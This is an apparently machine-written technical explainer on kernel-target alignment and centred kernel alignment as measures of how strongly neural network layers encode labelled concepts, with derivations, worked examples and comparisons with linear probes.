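# Kernel-target alignment as a measure of concept encoding in neural network layers

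## What kernel-target alignment compares

Kernel-target alignment (KTA) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the similarities within a set of data match the data's labels. Machine-learning researchers proposed it in 2001 as a way to choose between similarity functions before training a classifier. Researchers can also use it to measure how strongly one layer of a neural network reflects some property of the inputs, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. They need only the layer's internal numbers and the reviews' labels to calculate it, and can then compare the result across layers.

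In kernel-target alignment (KTA), "alignment" means resemblance between two tables of numbers. In AI safety, the word more often means agreement between what an AI system does and what people want from it, which KTA does not measure. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in a related sense, for the degree to which the internal representations of different systems agree. KTA instead compares a layer with a set of labels.

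### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. In a large language model, this list often has thousands of entries. Each layer of a language model produces a list for every token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher has to pick one or take an average. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models represent abstract rules, uses the list at the last position of the text.

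A concept is a property of inputs that a researcher defines by labelling examples. For sentiment, the researcher collects $n$ reviews and labels each positive review +1 and each negative review −1. The labels form a column of numbers, $y$.

The standard tool for finding a concept in a layer is a probe, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from activations. The classifier is typically linear, meaning it multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the products and predicts +1 if the total passes a threshold. High accuracy is evidence that the layer contains information about the concept. Probes can reveal privacy problems, such as a speech model retaining the speaker's identity. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe on the speech model wav2vec2-base recovered speaker identity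 with 94.5% balanced accuracy at the best layer.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the opposite concern about complex probes, which may learn features that the network does not use. Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a type of classifier, set its training options, hold back some data for testing, and repeat the training for every layer. KTA has no weights to train, but it does depend on some choices, starting with the similarity function.

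### Kernels and Gram matrices

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The simplest is the linear kernel, the dot product of two activations, which multiplies their corresponding entries and adds up the results. The dot product is positive when the activations point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. Its magnitude also grows with the length of the activations. Another common choice, the Gaussian or RBF kernel, falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two activations grows.

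Applying a kernel to every pair of inputs in a sample of $n$ inputs gives the Gram matrix $K$, an $n \times n$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the similarity of input $i$ to input $j$. If $X$ is the table of activations, with one row for each input, the linear kernel gives $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$, where $X^{\mathsf T}$ is $X$ with its rows and columns swapped.

The size of a Gram matrix depends only on the number of inputs, so 100 reviews give a 100 by 100 matrix whether the layer has 50 neurons or 5,000. This allows layers of different widths to be compared. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) use this property in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They measure the similarity between every pair of examples within each representation, then compare the two patterns of similarity. They took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare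 brain areas, individuals and species. A column of labels can also be compared with a layer once it is converted into a matrix of the same size.

### The ideal kernel and the formula

The table for the labels comes from *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, the 2001 paper by Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues that introduced the measure. They suggest thinking of a kernel as an expert who gives an opinion on whether two data points belong to the same class. An expert who knew the labels would answer +1 for every pair with the same label and −1 for every other pair. Each label is itself +1 or −1, so multiplying the two labels gives this answer. Cristianini and colleagues therefore call the product of the labels the ideal kernel for the task. Its Gram matrix is $yy^{\mathsf T}$, the label kernel.

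KTA is the cosine similarity between the layer's Gram matrix and the label kernel. To calculate it, treat each table as one long list of $n^2$ numbers, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

$$\mathrm{KTA} = \frac{y^{\mathsf T} K y}{n\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of $y_i y_j K_{ij}$ over all pairs, which equals the total similarity of pairs with the same label minus the total similarity of pairs with different labels. The Frobenius norm $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The label kernel has $n^2$ entries, each +1 or −1, so its Frobenius norm is $n$.

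Multiplying every activation by the same nonzero number leaves KTA unchanged, because the factor cancels. Swapping the two class labels also leaves it unchanged, because the product of two labels stays the same when both change sign. With a linear kernel, KTA cannot be negative, because $y^{\mathsf T}XX^{\mathsf T}y$ is a sum of squares. It reaches 1 only if all positive inputs have the same activation and all negative inputs have its exact opposite, which no realistic layer will achieve.

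### Example: two layers and four reviews

Four film reviews have sentiment labels $y = (+,+,-,-)$. They also differ in length, a nuisance property with values $z = (+,-,+,-)$, where + means long and − means short. Each sentiment has one long review and one short one, so length carries no information about sentiment.

Layer A has two neurons. The first outputs the sentiment value and the second outputs the length value, so the long positive review has the activation (1, 1) and the short negative review has (−1, −1). Layer B is identical except that its first neuron outputs twice the sentiment value, which gives (2, 1) and (−2, −1) for the same two reviews.

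Each Gram matrix has 16 entries. They fall into four groups of four:

| Pair of reviews | Label kernel | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review with itself | +1 | 2 | 5 |
| Same sentiment, different length | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| Different sentiment, same length | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Different sentiment, different length | −1 | −2 | −5 |

For layer A, the numerator is 4 × (2 + 0 − 0 + 2) = 16. The norm is √(4 × (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)) = √32 ≈ 5.66. With $n = 4$, KTA is 16 / (4 × 5.66) ≈ 0.707.

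For layer B, the numerator is 4 × (5 + 3 + 3 + 5) = 64 and the norm is √(4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25)) = √272, or about 16.49. KTA is 64 / (4 × 16.49) = 0.970.

The table shows the reason for the difference. In layer A, two positive reviews of different length have a similarity of 0 because their agreement on sentiment and their disagreement on length cancel out. The label kernel has +1 for the same pair. In layer B, sentiment outweighs length, so the pair's similarity is 3.

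A linear probe would classify all four reviews correctly in both layers, because the sign of the first neuron gives the right label. KTA differs between the layers, at 0.707 and 0.970, because it depends on how large the concept is relative to everything else the layer represents. If the first neuron in the layer with the lower score output only half the sentiment value, KTA would drop to 0.243, but the probe would still make no mistakes.

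Cristianini and colleagues give a formula that covers all of these cases. Suppose a kernel is a weighted sum of label kernels, each for a different way of dividing the inputs into two classes, and these divisions are uncorrelated. KTA for one division is then its weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In layer B, the weights are 4 for sentiment and 1 for length, because the kernel squares the factor of 2, so KTA is 4/√17 = 0.970 for sentiment and 1/√17 = 0.243 for length.

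### Origin, and the addition of centring

Cristianini and colleagues developed KTA for kernel methods, not for neural network layers. Kernel methods are a family of learning algorithms that includes the support vector machine. They combine a general-purpose learner with a kernel chosen for the problem, and they perform badly if the kernel does not suit the labels. Finding a good kernel by trial and error means training a classifier for each candidate. KTA is quicker because it needs only the Gram matrix and the training labels.

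The 2001 paper supports this proposal with a proof and a small set of experiments. The proof shows that KTA on a random sample stays close to its expected value, within a margin proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. In the experiments, the researchers adjusted a kernel to raise its alignment on labelled data, then measured alignment on the remaining data. The improvement mostly carried over, but not on a breast cancer data set when they used a linear kernel and only 20% of the labels. In that case, alignment rose to 0.273 on the labelled part but was 0.034 on the rest, below the original kernel's 0.081.

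A weakness of the original formula is that any component that all activations share lowers KTA, even though it carries no information. For example, if layer A had a third neuron that output 2 for all four reviews, a probe could ignore it, but it would add 4 to every entry of the Gram matrix. The norm would rise from 5.66 to 16.97 while the numerator stayed at 16, so KTA would fall from 0.707 to 0.236.

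The remedy is to subtract the average activation from every activation before calculating the Gram matrix. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, made this step part of the definition. In matrix form it uses the centring matrix $H = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}/n$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying $K$ by $H$ on both sides gives the Gram matrix of the centred activations, and multiplying $y$ by $H$ subtracts the average label. Centred KTA is then

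$$\mathrm{KTA}_c = \frac{y^{\mathsf T} H K H y}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert Hy\rVert^2}$$

When the classes are the same size, the average label is 0 and $\lVert Hy\rVert^2 = n$. In the example with the constant third neuron, centring restores the value of 0.707. Centring also corrects a distortion that appears when one class is larger than the other. From here on, "the score" means centred KTA with a linear kernel unless stated otherwise.

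Subtracting the average entry of the Gram matrix from every entry has a different effect from centring the activations. Cortes and colleagues reject it because it has no direct bearing on linear prediction, whereas centring the activations does.

Cortes and colleagues also tested whether centring matters on real data. For five data sets, they calculated the correlation between each version of KTA and the accuracy that a range of kernels achieved. The centred version's correlation was between 0.94 and 1.00 on all five. The uncentred version's was close to that on most of them but was −0.45 on the data set called splice, where it tended to give worse kernels higher scores. They also report that the 2001 paper's proof that high alignment guarantees a good classifier contains errors, and they supply a proof for the centred version. These results are a good reason to prefer the centred formula,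 but they concern kernels intended for use in a classifier and do not test the formula on the layers of a trained network.

### HSIC and CKA

Two other measures share the numerator of centred KTA, and readers will meet both in the literature on neural networks.

The first is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. For two Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ over the same inputs, the usual estimate is

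$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. If $L$ is the label kernel, this becomes $y^{\mathsf T}HKHy/(n-1)^2$. HSIC is therefore centred KTA without the normalisation. With a linear kernel it has a simple meaning: take the covariance of each neuron with the label, square it, and add up the squares.

HSIC is not normalised, so it is unsuitable for comparing layers whose activations differ in size. In the example, HSIC is 16/9 = 1.78 for layer A and 64/9 = 7.11 for layer B. Doubling the activations of both neurons in layer A would also give 7.11, without changing the balance between sentiment and length. Centred KTA would stay at 0.707.

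In *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) used HSIC to choose the input features most relevant to a set of labels. They showed that for two classes, with labels weighted by class size, selecting features by HSIC amounts to selecting them by unnormalised KTA, apart from an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

Their paper also explains what a linear kernel misses. With unlimited data, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if activations and labels are independent, but with a linear kernel it can also be zero when they are dependent but uncorrelated. Suppose the concept in the four reviews is "positive and long, or negative and short", so the labels are (+,−,−,+). The two neurons of layer A fully determine this concept, but the linear-kernel score is exactly 0 and a linear probe also fails. Song and colleagues built a test of this kind,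 with 2 relevant dimensions among 22, and their method with a Gaussian kernel found the right two even in small samples.

The second measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert HLH\rVert_F}$$

This is normalised HSIC, the same formula that Cortes and colleagues gave for any two kernels. When $L$ is the label kernel, the formula gives centred KTA. If $L$ is instead the Gram matrix of a second layer, it measures how similar the two layers are, a use that Kornblith and colleagues made common. They trained networks with the same architecture from different random initialisations and found that CKA could match corresponding layers, which earlier measures had failed to do.

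Kornblith and colleagues also defend CKA's sensitivity to stretching. In the example, layer B is layer A with one axis stretched, and the score changes. A measure that ignored every such stretch would resemble a probe, which can compensate by adjusting its weights. But they prove that such a measure would give the same result for all layers whose activations are linearly independent across the sample, which can easily happen when a layer has at least as many neurons as the sample has inputs.

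Recent work on language models mostly uses CKA to compare one set of activations with another. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compares Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on a set of programming problems and finds the highest similarity between layers at about the same relative depth. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* uses CKA to compare activations within a single layer for two groups of inputs that express the same rule in different vocabularies. Neither comparison uses a label kernel, so a high value in such studies does not directly measure how well a layer encodes a concept that a human has named.

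### Encoding and use

A high score shows that a layer encodes a concept, meaning that the layer's activations are statistically related to the labels. It does not show that the model uses the concept, which would require the model's output to depend causally on what the layer encodes.

If the layer after layer B gives B's first neuron a weight of zero, the rest of the network receives only the length of the review, and changing the first neuron cannot affect the output. The score for sentiment is still 0.970, because it is computed only from layer B's activations and the labels.

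Researchers who work with probes have known for years that a layer can contain information the network doesn't use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this distinction between available information and causal use as well established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions, for example, that a layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

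The labels can also be misleading. *Beyond Decodability* gives the example of a probe for grammatical category in a language model, which may do well because the activations identify the individual word, and the word usually determines the category. KTA has the same risk because any property that correlates with the labels will raise the numerator.

Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises an early method by Elazar and colleagues, who found the directions from which a probe could read a property, removed them from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

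*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more detailed experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The researchers took a probe that separates true from false statements and broke it down into features from a sparse autoencoder, which is a dictionary of patterns that together reconstruct the model's activations. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features. The experiment covers one kind of concept and did not involve KTA. Applying its result to KTA is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a probe and a KTA score both use the same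 activations and labels.

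## What the score measures in a layer's geometry

The formula for centred KTA is a sum over every pair of inputs, which is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. For a two-class concept and a linear kernel, it simplifies to an expression that depends only on the distance between the average activations of the two classes and the overall spread of the activations. This expression shows what makes a layer score high or low, and why the score can rank two layers in the opposite order from a probe.

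### Deriving the formula

Suppose a share $p$ of all inputs have the label +1 and the rest have −1. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations of the two classes, and let $d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ be the mean difference. The derivation uses the population score, the value the score approaches as the sample grows.

The starting point is a version of kernel alignment that uses covariances instead of pairs, which Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) set out in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*. For an activation $x$ and a label $y$, the centred version is

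$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert \operatorname{Cov}(x,y)\rVert^2}{\lVert S\rVert_F\,\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

Here $\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)$ is the vector of each neuron's covariance with the label. $S$ is the total covariance matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ over all inputs.

Let $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ be the centred activation and label of one input, and $\tilde x'$ and $\tilde y'$ those of a second, independently drawn input. The numerator of the score is the average of $\tilde y\,\tilde y'\,\tilde x^{\mathsf T}\tilde x'$ over such pairs. Because the two inputs are independent, this equals the dot product of the average of $\tilde y\tilde x$ over single inputs with itself, which is $\lVert\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)\rVert^2$. Cortes and colleagues use the same step to prove that alignment is never negative. A similar calculation shows that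 the average squared entry of the centred Gram matrix is $\lVert S\rVert_F^2$.

The next step is to work out the covariance with the label. The overall average activation is $p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-$. The positive class's average differs from it by $(1-p)d$ and the negative class's average by $-pd$. Multiplying each of these by its label and its class share, then adding, gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y) = p(1-p)d + (1-p)p\,d = 2p(1-p)\,d$$

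The variance of the label is $4p(1-p)$. Substituting both results and cancelling leaves

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert S\rVert_F}, \qquad S = S_W + p(1-p)\,dd^{\mathsf T}$$

The second equation splits the total covariance into two parts. The first, $S_W$, is the within-class covariance, which is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class share. The second comes from the difference between the class means.

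In Layer A from the earlier example, the mean difference for sentiment is (2, 0), and the two neurons are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. With $p = 1/2$, the formula gives a score of 0.25 × 4 / √2 = 0.707, the same value as the sum over pairs.

### What changes the score

The numerator $p(1-p)\lVert d\rVert^2$ is the variance that the gap between the classes produces, and it equals the Frobenius norm of the between-class part of $S$. The score is therefore the norm of that part divided by the norm of all of $S$. Any variation within a class makes the denominator larger than the numerator, so the score equals 1 only if all inputs in each class have the same activation.

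Rotating the activations changes neither the length of $d$ nor the Frobenius norm of $S$, so the score stays the same. Shifting or uniformly rescaling them doesn't change the score either. Insensitivity to scale matters when comparing models, because their activations can differ greatly in scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured the average within-class variance per dimension at one layer of several language models, and found it was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B.

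Stretching a single direction does change the score, as in the step from layer A to layer B, because it changes how much of the variance comes from the concept. The spread of the remaining variance matters as well as its amount. Effective dimension is the number of directions that carry substantial variance, calculated as the squared sum of the eigenvalues of $S$ divided by the sum of their squares. The eigenvalues are the variances along the layer's principal directions. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) use this quantity, under the name participation ratio, in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Rearranging the formula for the score gives

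$$\text{score} = (\text{share of total variance between the classes}) \times \sqrt{\text{effective dimension}}$$

A concept can account for the same share of variance in two layers and still have very different scores. For example, suppose the concept accounts for 10% of a layer's variance and a single nuisance direction accounts for the other 90%. The score is 0.11. If the 90% is instead spread evenly over 100 directions, the score is 0.74. The scores differ because the Frobenius norm in the denominator squares each eigenvalue, so one large nuisance direction increases it far more than many small ones with the same total variance.

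### Comparison with the best linear probe

A linear probe can give a noisy direction less weight, so its accuracy depends on how $d$ compares with the noise in each direction. The standard closed-form probe is Fisher's discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker write its weights as $w \propto S_W^{-1}d$, where the inverse matrix reduces the weight on directions in which inputs of the same class vary widely. If the activations of each class follow a normal distribution and the two distributions have the same covariance, no other classifier does better. For classes of equal size, its accuracy is then

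$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d^{\mathsf T}S_W^{-1}d}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the activations, including a stretch, leaves $d^{\mathsf T}S_W^{-1}d$ unchanged. The score lacks this property.

In the first of two numerical examples, the classes are the same size, their averages are 4 standard deviations apart, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The best probe places its threshold halfway between the averages, 2 standard deviations from each, and is right 97.7% of the time. Adding dimensions that contain only noise lowers the score but leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged, since the probe gives those dimensions zero weight. With $m$ dimensions, the numerator of the score is 0.25 × 16 = 4. The matrix $S$ has one eigenvalue of 5 and $m-1$ eigenvalues of 1, so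 its norm is $\sqrt{24+m}$. The score is therefore 4/√40 = 0.63 in 16 dimensions and 4/√4,120 = 0.06 in 4,096 dimensions.

Activations in a language model often have thousands of entries, so a layer can score only 0.06 even when a probe is almost perfect. Readers can conclude little from the score without knowing how the rest of the variance is distributed.

The second example reverses a ranking. Layer P has two dimensions. Along one, the class averages are 1 apart and the noise variance is 0.01. The other is a nuisance dimension with variance 100. Layer Q has a single dimension, with class averages 2 apart and noise variance 1. The classes are again equal in size.

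| Layer | Score | $d^{\mathsf T}S_W^{-1}d$ | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, 16 dimensions | 0.63 | 16 | 97.7% |
| Example 1, 4,096 dimensions | 0.06 | 16 | 97.7% |
| Layer P | 0.0025 | 100 | over 99.9999% |
| Layer Q | 0.50 | 4 | 84.1% |

The score for layer Q is 200 times the score for layer P, yet a probe is wrong about one time in six on Q and almost never on P. Researchers should choose P if they want the layer with more recoverable information about the concept, and Q if they want the layer where the concept dominates the activity.

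In layer P, the best probe points along the mean difference. The two directions differ when neurons share noise. Suppose one neuron outputs the label plus noise of variance 1, and a second neuron outputs only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label exactly, so a linear probe can be perfect. The mean difference is (2, 0), because the second neuron has the same average in both classes. A probe along the mean difference uses only the first neuron and is right 84% of the time if the noise is normal. The score is 0.378. It depends on the length of the mean difference and has no term for the benefit of cancelling noise.

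However, the mean difference is also useful for steering. In three language models, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for steering truthfulness and sentiment were closer to the mean difference than the best probe's direction was.

### The spectral view

Another way to write the score uses the layer's principal components, the coordinates of the activations along the eigenvectors of $S$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of component $i$, and let $c_i$ be the squared correlation between that component and the label. Cristianini and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for a Gram matrix, and Insulla and colleagues give a population version. In this notation the score is

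$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

The score can be compared with $R^2 = \sum_i c_i$, the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on the activations explains. $R^2$ counts the correlation with every component equally, whereas the score multiplies each correlation by the component's variance. The score is therefore high only when the label correlates with the largest components.

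In layer P, the largest component is the nuisance direction, with variance 100 and no correlation with the label. The other component has variance 0.26 and a squared correlation of 0.96 with the label. The score is 0.26 × 0.96 / 100 = 0.0025, while $R^2$ is 0.96. In layer Q, which has only one component, the score and $R^2$ are both 0.5.

For a layer with given eigenvalues, the score is highest when the label lines up perfectly with the largest component, and it then equals $\lambda_1/\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. Cristianini and colleagues conclude that a kernel can align more closely with a target when its spectrum is more peaked, meaning a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. A layer that represents many unrelated properties with equal strength cannot have a high score for any of them. With 100 equal and uncorrelated components, the maximum score is 0.1.

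Two layers can have the same score even if the label is distributed very differently across their components. Canatar and Pehlevan address this with cumulative power in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Cumulative power is the sum of the label's power in each of the $k$ components with the largest variance, divided by the sum over all components. The power in component $i$ is $c_i$ in the formula above. If cumulative power reaches nearly 1 within a few components, the label depends mostly on directions of high variance.

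Cumulative power is also related, in theory, to how quickly kernel regression learns a target. Kernel regression fits a linear function in the kernel's feature space, and it first learns the part of the target that lies along the largest components. Canatar and Pehlevan explain that if a component's eigenvalue $\eta$ is well separated from its neighbours, roughly $1/\eta$ training examples are enough to learn the target up to that component. The remaining error is about 1 minus the cumulative power at that point. A probe with enough data can read the concept from layer P almost perfectly, but a learner with few examples would fit the nuisance direction first. A low score can therefore signal that the concept is harder to learn from the layer, which is an argument for taking variance into account.

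The same paper illustrates the measure with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a data set with 10 classes. In the worst of 36 networks, with a test accuracy of 58.2%, training concentrated the labels' power on the training images in the first 10 components of the last hidden layer, but hardly improved the distribution in the layer before it.

Weighting by variance makes the score insensitive to low-variance components, even when they matter. Canatar and Pehlevan cite earlier work which found that CKA barely changes when researchers delete important components with small eigenvalues. In layer P, an extreme case, deleting the dimension that carries the concept would reduce the score by only 0.0025, but a probe could no longer detect the concept.

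### What a high score guarantees

In the spectral formula, no single eigenvalue can exceed $\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$, so the score cannot exceed $R^2$. If a layer has a population score of 0.8, a linear regression on that layer can therefore explain at least 80% of the label's variance. A low score does not imply a low $R^2$, as layer P shows.

For normal distributions with a shared covariance and classes of equal size, this inequality means that the best probe on a layer with score $s$ is right at least $\Phi(\sqrt{s/(1-s)})$ of the time. This minimum accuracy is 84% for a score of 0.5 and 97.7% for a score of 0.8. Layer Q's best probe has exactly the minimum accuracy for its score, while the best probe on the 4,096-dimensional layer in the first example is far above its minimum of about 60%.

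In their 2001 paper, Cristianini and colleagues give a theorem with a similar purpose for the Parzen window classifier, which averages the labels of known examples, weighted by their similarity to the new input, and predicts the sign of the result. They state that, with high probability, the classifier's error is at most 1 minus the measured alignment, plus terms for sampling error. With a centred linear kernel, this classifier projects the activation onto the difference between the class means and places its threshold at the overall average, so the theorem would link the score directly to the accuracy of a very simple probe.

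Cortes and colleagues found a gap in the proof and in a version from 2002. To follow it, take the root-mean-square similarity of one input to all others and divide it by the root-mean-square similarity over all pairs. Both proofs implicitly assume that the largest value of this ratio is 1. But the largest value of a quantity is generally above its average. Cortes and colleagues call the largest ratio $\Gamma$ and keep it in their own theorem, which covers the centred kernel. For classes of equal size, it says

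$$\text{error} \le 1 - \frac{\text{score}}{\Gamma}$$

Their account of the gap is correct, but they overstate one detail. The assumption holds if every input has the same root-mean-square similarity to the rest, whereas they write that it requires a constant squared kernel. Layers A and B meet the weaker condition, with $\Gamma = 1$, even though their squared kernel values differ from pair to pair. The theorem limits the error to 29% for layer A and 3% for layer B, but the true error is zero in both.

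In a real layer, some activations are much longer than others, so $\Gamma$ will usually be larger than 1. If the activations are normally distributed, $\Gamma$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues point to a probabilistic version, which uses the fact that the ratio for a random input is at most $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Even when $\Gamma = 1$, the bound guarantees a result better than guessing only if the score is above 0.5.

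For a linear kernel, a simpler argument uses least-squares regression, whose average squared error in predicting the label is $4p(1-p)(1-R^2)$, which is at most $1-R^2$. Every input that the regression puts on the wrong side of zero has a squared error of at least 1, so the regression's classification error is also at most $1-R^2$. The score never exceeds $R^2$, so the classification error is at most 1 minus the score. The limit in the 2001 theorem therefore holds in the population for this classifier, without $\Gamma$. This does not repair the original proof, which concerns a different classifier.

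### Readouts with limited weights

The score can also be interpreted as a measure of what a constrained linear readout can extract. Harvey and colleagues developed this interpretation for measures that compare two neural networks. They start with a target $z$, a column containing one number for each of $M$ inputs, and choose weights $w$ to maximise

$$\tfrac{1}{M}\,z^{\mathsf T}Xw - \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{\mathsf T}Gw$$

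The first term rewards a readout $Xw$ that matches the target. The second term is a penalty, and the matrix $G$ determines what it applies to. The best weights are $w = \tfrac{1}{M}G^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}z$.

If $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty applies only to the size of the weights. If the target is also the centred concept label, the best weights are proportional to the mean difference. If $G$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the penalty applies to the variance of the output, and the best weights are those of ordinary least squares. Using the covariance matrix plus a multiple of the identity gives ridge regression, and increasing the ridge penalty moves the readout from the least-squares probe towards the mean difference.

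Harvey and colleagues then decode the same random targets from two networks, using targets that are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance. They prove that when the penalty applies only to the weights, the average agreement between the two readouts, after normalisation, is linear CKA. With the covariance penalty, the same calculation gives a similarity measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two sets of variables.

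Replacing the second network with the label turns CKA into the score. A readout from the label can reproduce only the part of a random target that follows the concept, so the score is high when the concept accounts for most of what a readout with small weights can extract from the layer. It falls when the layer supports strong readouts of many other targets. This is why the score falls in the first numerical example, where extra dimensions make many other targets readable but leave the concept just as readable as before.

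The choice of penalty also explains why layers P and Q swap ranks. Reading the concept from layer P requires a large weight on a signal with a small range, so the penalty is large if it applies to the weights and small if it applies to the output's variance. Rescaling the activations so that their covariance matrix is the identity would remove the difference between the two penalties. In $m$ dimensions the score would then equal $R^2/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.68 for P and 0.50 for Q.

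Harvey and colleagues note that a linear decoder with a penalty on its weights keeps its accuracy under shifts and rotations, which also leave CKA unchanged. Their results are averages over many regression targets, and they leave extensions to linear classifiers for future work. The link between a high score for a particular concept and an accurate classifier comes from the inequality between the score and $R^2$, not from these results.

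### What a score of zero means

As long as both classes occur and the activations vary, the population score is zero only if $d$ is zero, meaning that the two classes have the same average activation. In a finite sample the two averages will differ slightly by chance.

Equal averages have a strong consequence for probes. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

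- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every neuron has zero covariance with the label.
- No linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss function.

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. It is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a probe.

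One direction of the proof replaces each activation with the average of its class. Because the loss is convex and the predictor is linear, this replacement cannot raise the expected loss. If the class averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every input, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the original one. The other direction assumes that the class averages differ and starts from the best constant predictor. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is then proportional to the difference between the averages, so a small step along that difference lowers the loss.

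The score and an optimally trained linear probe therefore agree completely about zero, although they can disagree about everything above it.

The condition on the loss function matters because classification accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a layer has one neuron and the two classes are equal in size. For positive inputs, the neuron outputs 1 90% of the time and −9 otherwise. For negative inputs, it outputs −1 90% of the time and 9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the score is 0, and the best probe under cross-entropy loss is a constant. Yet the sign of the neuron's output predicts the concept correctly 90% of the time.

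He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* about the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a score ranks a random positive input above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class averages are equal, as in the example with one neuron, where it is 0.81. But a logistic probe trained to its optimum on data with equal class averages has a constant output, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. Outliers that cancel out a difference between typical inputs can therefore prevent both the alignment score and a standard probe from detecting a concept.

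### Concepts that a linear kernel misses

A nonlinear predictor may also succeed where the linear score is zero. One example is the earlier concept "positive and long, or negative and short", which is called an exclusive-or concept because it depends on whether two properties match. Layer A's score for it is 0 because both classes have an average activation of (0, 0). The label has no correlation with either of the layer's two components, so all of its power lies in a direction where the linear kernel's eigenvalue is zero. Canatar and Pehlevan note that kernel regression cannot learn the part of a target that lies in such a direction.

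A Gaussian kernel can detect the concept because its value does not have to change in proportion to the coordinates. With a kernel width of 1, two reviews in layer A have a similarity of 1 if they are identical, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ if they differ in one property and $e^{-4} = 0.018$ if they differ in both. For the exclusive-or label, the uncentred average of similarity times label agreement is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - 2 \times 0.135 + 0.018\right) = 0.187$$

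Centring leaves this average unchanged because the classes are balanced. Dividing it by the root-mean-square entry of the centred Gram matrix gives a centred KTA of 0.47 for the exclusive-or concept. Sentiment alone scores 0.62 with the same kernel, so the kernel still aligns better with the simpler concept.

These values depend on the Gaussian kernel's width. At a width of 4, the kernel is nearly linear over the distances in this example, and KTA for the exclusive-or concept falls to 0.04. At an extremely small width, every review is similar only to itself, so any division of the four reviews into two equal classes has a KTA of 0.58, even a meaningless one. A nonzero KTA with a Gaussian kernel is therefore not by itself evidence that a layer organises inputs by the concept.

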